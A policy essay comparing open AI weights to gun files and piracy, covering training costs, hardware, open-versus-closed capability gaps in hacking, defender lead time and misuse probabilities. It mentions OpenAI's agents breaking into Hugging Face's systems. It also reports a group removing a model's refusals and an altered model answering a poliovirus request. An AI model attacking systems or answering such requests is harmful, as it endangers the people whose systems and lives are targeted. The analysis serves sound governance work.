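People on both sides of the debate over open weights compare the weights to guns. Opponents of a ban adapt the old American gun owners' slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post whose author is neutral on a ban, gives their version as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". These opponents expect bad people to get the weights despite a ban, and want good people to have them for defence.

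MacCarthy answers that the slogan never stopped governments around the world from banning guns, which he credits with a great improvement in public safety. Governments also keep laws against copyright infringement and child abuse images, even though those laws don't stop everyone. According to 3D Printing Industry, supporters of controls on 3D printers similarly argue that even imperfect barriers may deter opportunists and help the police trace guns.

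The gun-rights group Open Source Defense argues in *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* that dangerous technology should be in many hands because the good it does will counteract the harm. It wants Americans to think of making and owning AI the way they think of the right to bear arms.

MacCarthy compares weights to guns, but they are more like gun files, because deleting one copy leaves the others intact. A programmer blogging at jyn.dev makes the closer comparison, to piracy, and predicts that banned weights would reappear on file-sharing sites. That prediction is probably right, but weights also differ from gun files and films in ways unrelated to copying, and some of those differences make weights easier to control.

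### Who can make the file

One hobbyist with free design software can draw a gun part, and other hobbyists can build the gun. A journalist for Reason (2026) put together two homemade guns in a couple of hours. When he tried them, the worst problem was a magazine that slipped out.

Training a leading AI model requires the resources of an organisation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about a week to do this. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips about 19 months. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would cost about $3 million for Kimi K2.5 and $280 million for Grok 4. Actual costs would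 be higher, because chips rarely run at full speed and developers also pay for data, salaries and failed experiments.

This difference makes new leading AI models easier for a government to stop than new gun designs, because it can start with a short list of companies instead of having to find amateurs who may be anonymous.

The list gets longer as the technology ages, though. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and Grok 4, an American model, scored 147, so Moonshot matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about 1 per cent of the computing. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4's computing speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Even if the true share were 5 per cent, catching up would still take far less computing than leading.

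Distillation may explain part of this. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not level with them. Anthropic sells the kind of model that other companies distil, so it has an interest in this account. But distillation needs only a model's answers, so a company can lose some of its lead without publishing its weights.

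Altering a finished model is even cheaper. In 2024 NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, expected the gap between the cost of training a model and customising one to keep widening. A group called DeAlignAI has published a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash with its refusals removed. According to jyn.dev, the group claims that this version refuses nothing on a test of harmful requests. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who told a similarly altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone but not that the instructions would have worked.

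Adding a new ability to a model is harder than removing its refusals. Astral Codex Ten finds it reassuring that people who hold a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve it as a leading developer could. The history of GLM-5.3 weakens that point somewhat. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first and largest stage. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another well-funded group could have tried something similar. However, Z.ai has far more chips and engineers than a hobbyist, and the improvement may still have been expensive.

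### What it takes to run the file

Where a gun file needs a printer and usually some metal parts, a model needs enough computer memory to hold its weights, plus some room to work. At 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes, and rounding to 4 bits cuts that to a quarter. For three open-weight models from 2026, the sizes are roughly:

| Model | Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
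|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

The rounded Gemma model fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. According to jyn.dev, running GLM-5.3 Flash takes hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000, such as an Apple desktop computer with 256 GB of memory, which starts at about $9,500. Someone running Kimi K3 at home would need at least six of those computers, which would cost about $57,000, and would have to make them work as one.

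Hardware therefore keeps the largest models out of most homes, but only for a while. *Open-weight models* reports Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A person who cannot run this year's leading model may be able to run an equally capable one next year on a machine they already own.

They can also rent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates the cost of having a model attempt a long attack on a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. Those prices would not stop anyone with a serious plan.

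But renting involves another company. A government with jurisdiction over that company could require it to check its customers, as the federal kit rule requires sellers of unfinished gun frames to do.

The comparison with guns makes small models look easier to control than they are. Every printed gun takes hours of work, more plastic and another barrel, so a shortage of barrels limits the number of guns. A computer that can run a model once can run it all day for the price of the electricity. A government also couldn't easily ration memory chips because, as jyn.dev points out, everything uses them.

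### How soon another model replaces a suppressed one

If a studio could delete every pirated copy of a film, nobody could pirate that film. Deleting every copy of a model would achieve less, because people want what the model can do, and another model may do it equally well.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the lag at three months.

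AISI looked only at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

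Other estimates for hacking are close to these. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months from the company Lyptus Research, and in October 2026 Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. These figures measure the time since a closed model first did as well as today's open one, so they don't predict how soon an open model will match today's best closed one. AISI saw unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026 and would not say whether open models would repeat them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

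Suppressing a single open release delays access by less than any of these gaps, because other open-weight developers are usually close behind. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Fifteen days later Z.ai released GLM-5, which scored less than two points lower on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error. If a government had stopped the first release but not the second, it would have delayed access to a model of similar capability by about two weeks. To get the full delay of four months or more, it would have to stop releases from every developer near the front, including those in other countries.

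### When a few months help defenders

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models preparation time. People who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals get an open model that can find the same ones.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has shown that this can work. Anthropic reports that Mozilla used its closed model Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in two weeks and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After getting access to the stronger Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* presents this as the result of defenders getting a new capability first.

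The Firefox browser is easy to repair because one organisation writes the repairs and most copies update themselves. Aspen Digital argues that defenders are now held back by checking each report, finding someone to write the repair and getting users to install it, rather than by finding flaws. A power company may need to send an engineer to the site or plan a shutdown to install a repair, so the main concern on jyn.dev is old systems that nobody updates. Four extra months for repairs could protect nearly every browser but hardly any power stations.

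Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a repair before users receive the update and work out what was wrong. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Holding the model back would have postponed this problem, but Mozilla could reduce it permanently by sending repairs to users sooner after publishing them.

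*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to chosen security partners for two weeks of testing before it released the weights. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws in widely used software, but a hospital may need longer just to schedule the update.

A delay also hurts defenders who depend on open models because they cannot get the best closed ones. The letter Microsoft published in July stressed their need for open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both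 may be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff than most hospitals.

A few months help much less against biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years at best. A government that gained four months would still be years away from having those defences. It might use the time for a faster measure, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders.

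An old model also becomes less useful for hacking as people repair the flaws it can find, so criminals who keep a copy will probably do worse with it each year. People can't patch the human body as they patch software, so a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen will be about as dangerous in ten years unless medicine finds better ways to prevent or treat the disease.

### What people use the file for

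A gun file's only purpose is to make a gun or part of one. That purpose is often lawful, but a government that restricts the file knows what it is taking away, and most lawful users can still buy a gun in a shop.

Weights, by contrast, serve many purposes. A small company can use them to keep confidential data in-house and to build a product on a model that its supplier cannot change or withdraw. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. The Atlantic Council points to regular use by American startups and scientists. Under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code", it argues against barring Americans from Chinese models.

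So lawful users lose much more from a ban on a capable model than from a ban on a gun design. How much more depends on what they could use instead. If a weaker open model can sort a company's invoices just as well, the company loses little when a government withholds the strongest one, but a laboratory that studies how the strongest models work has no substitute.

Weights are also harder to police because so many people use them lawfully. Someone with 200 gun designs on a laptop is at least interested in making guns, but someone with a language model could be a student, a translator or a thief. Investigators would need other evidence to tell which, such as what the person asked the model to do.

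Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by approving a medicine for particular uses. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the website software Drupal says he once wanted such a regulator for software but changed his mind because a general model has too many uses to approve. He would let developers publish by default. A government would block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move the download to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

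His second condition is hard to satisfy while comparable models appear within weeks of each other. Applied strictly, it could rule out action against every release, because each government could argue that another developer would soon release a similar model. Judging each release by what would happen if all the main developers withheld their models would avoid this problem, but it would require an agreement among their governments.

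### Many casual users or a few determined ones

The strength of the objection that "only outlaws will have AI" depends on how many outlaws it takes to do the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people download a dangerous model out of curiosity or spite, and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

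Now suppose a government gets the model removed from the well-known sites, and 90 per cent of these people give up. With 1,000 left, the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 10 per cent. The law has prevented most of the danger even though it didn't stop those 1,000 people, which is MacCarthy's point about guns.

Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten determined groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, almost the same as before. But these groups will spend an afternoon looking for another copy, so removing the model from popular sites does not lower that chance.

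A real population would include both casual users and groups. With the 10,000 casual users and the ten groups combined, the chance of at least one disaster is 87 per cent, and the same removal lowers it to 68 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile, but almost all the remaining risk comes from people the removal did not affect.

These figures assume that one group's success or failure makes no difference to another's, but in practice it often would. If all ten groups followed the same instructions that had a 10 per cent chance of being right, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a disaster would be 10 per cent instead of 65. On the other hand, the first group to succeed might publish its method and make the next attempt easier. The example also assumes that the people who give up are as capable as those who carry on. The least capable will probably give up first, so the real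 benefit of the removal would be smaller.

Each additional printed gun or viewer of a pirated film usually adds a limited amount of harm. The same is true of fake sexual images and simple fraud made with AI models, so the experience with guns and films is a fairly good guide to those harms. It is a poor guide to an attack in which one small group might kill thousands.

Which of the two cases applies also depends on what the model can do for a beginner. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Friction is valuable if a model mainly gives unskilled people a real chance, because the danger then comes from a large crowd, but it does little if the model mostly speeds up the work of experts. James Zhang complains that developers often leave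 such assumptions unstated. He proposes that before testing a model, they describe the technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time of the attacker they have in mind.

Astral Codex Ten notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one, so even determined attackers have usually been bad at it. Its author expects AI to make them slightly better before it makes them much better, and expects governments to ban open weights after the first small attack. He admits that because such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, a small attack may not come first. Even if one does, a ban could stop later releases but could not recall the model the attacker used. Relying on such a ban is therefore safe only if the models already public by then are not much more dangerous than the first attack suggests.

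The number of people who have a model is a poor guide to the risk of hacking, because one person can have the model make thousands of attempts. Someone who tries 10,000 poorly defended companies, with a 1-in-10,000 chance at each, has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, the same as the whole crowd of casual users in the first example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that security researchers found open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A rule that turned away nine out of ten downloaders would not limit how many attempts the remaining one could make. Fixing the flaws in the companies' defences would protect them from everyone who has the file.
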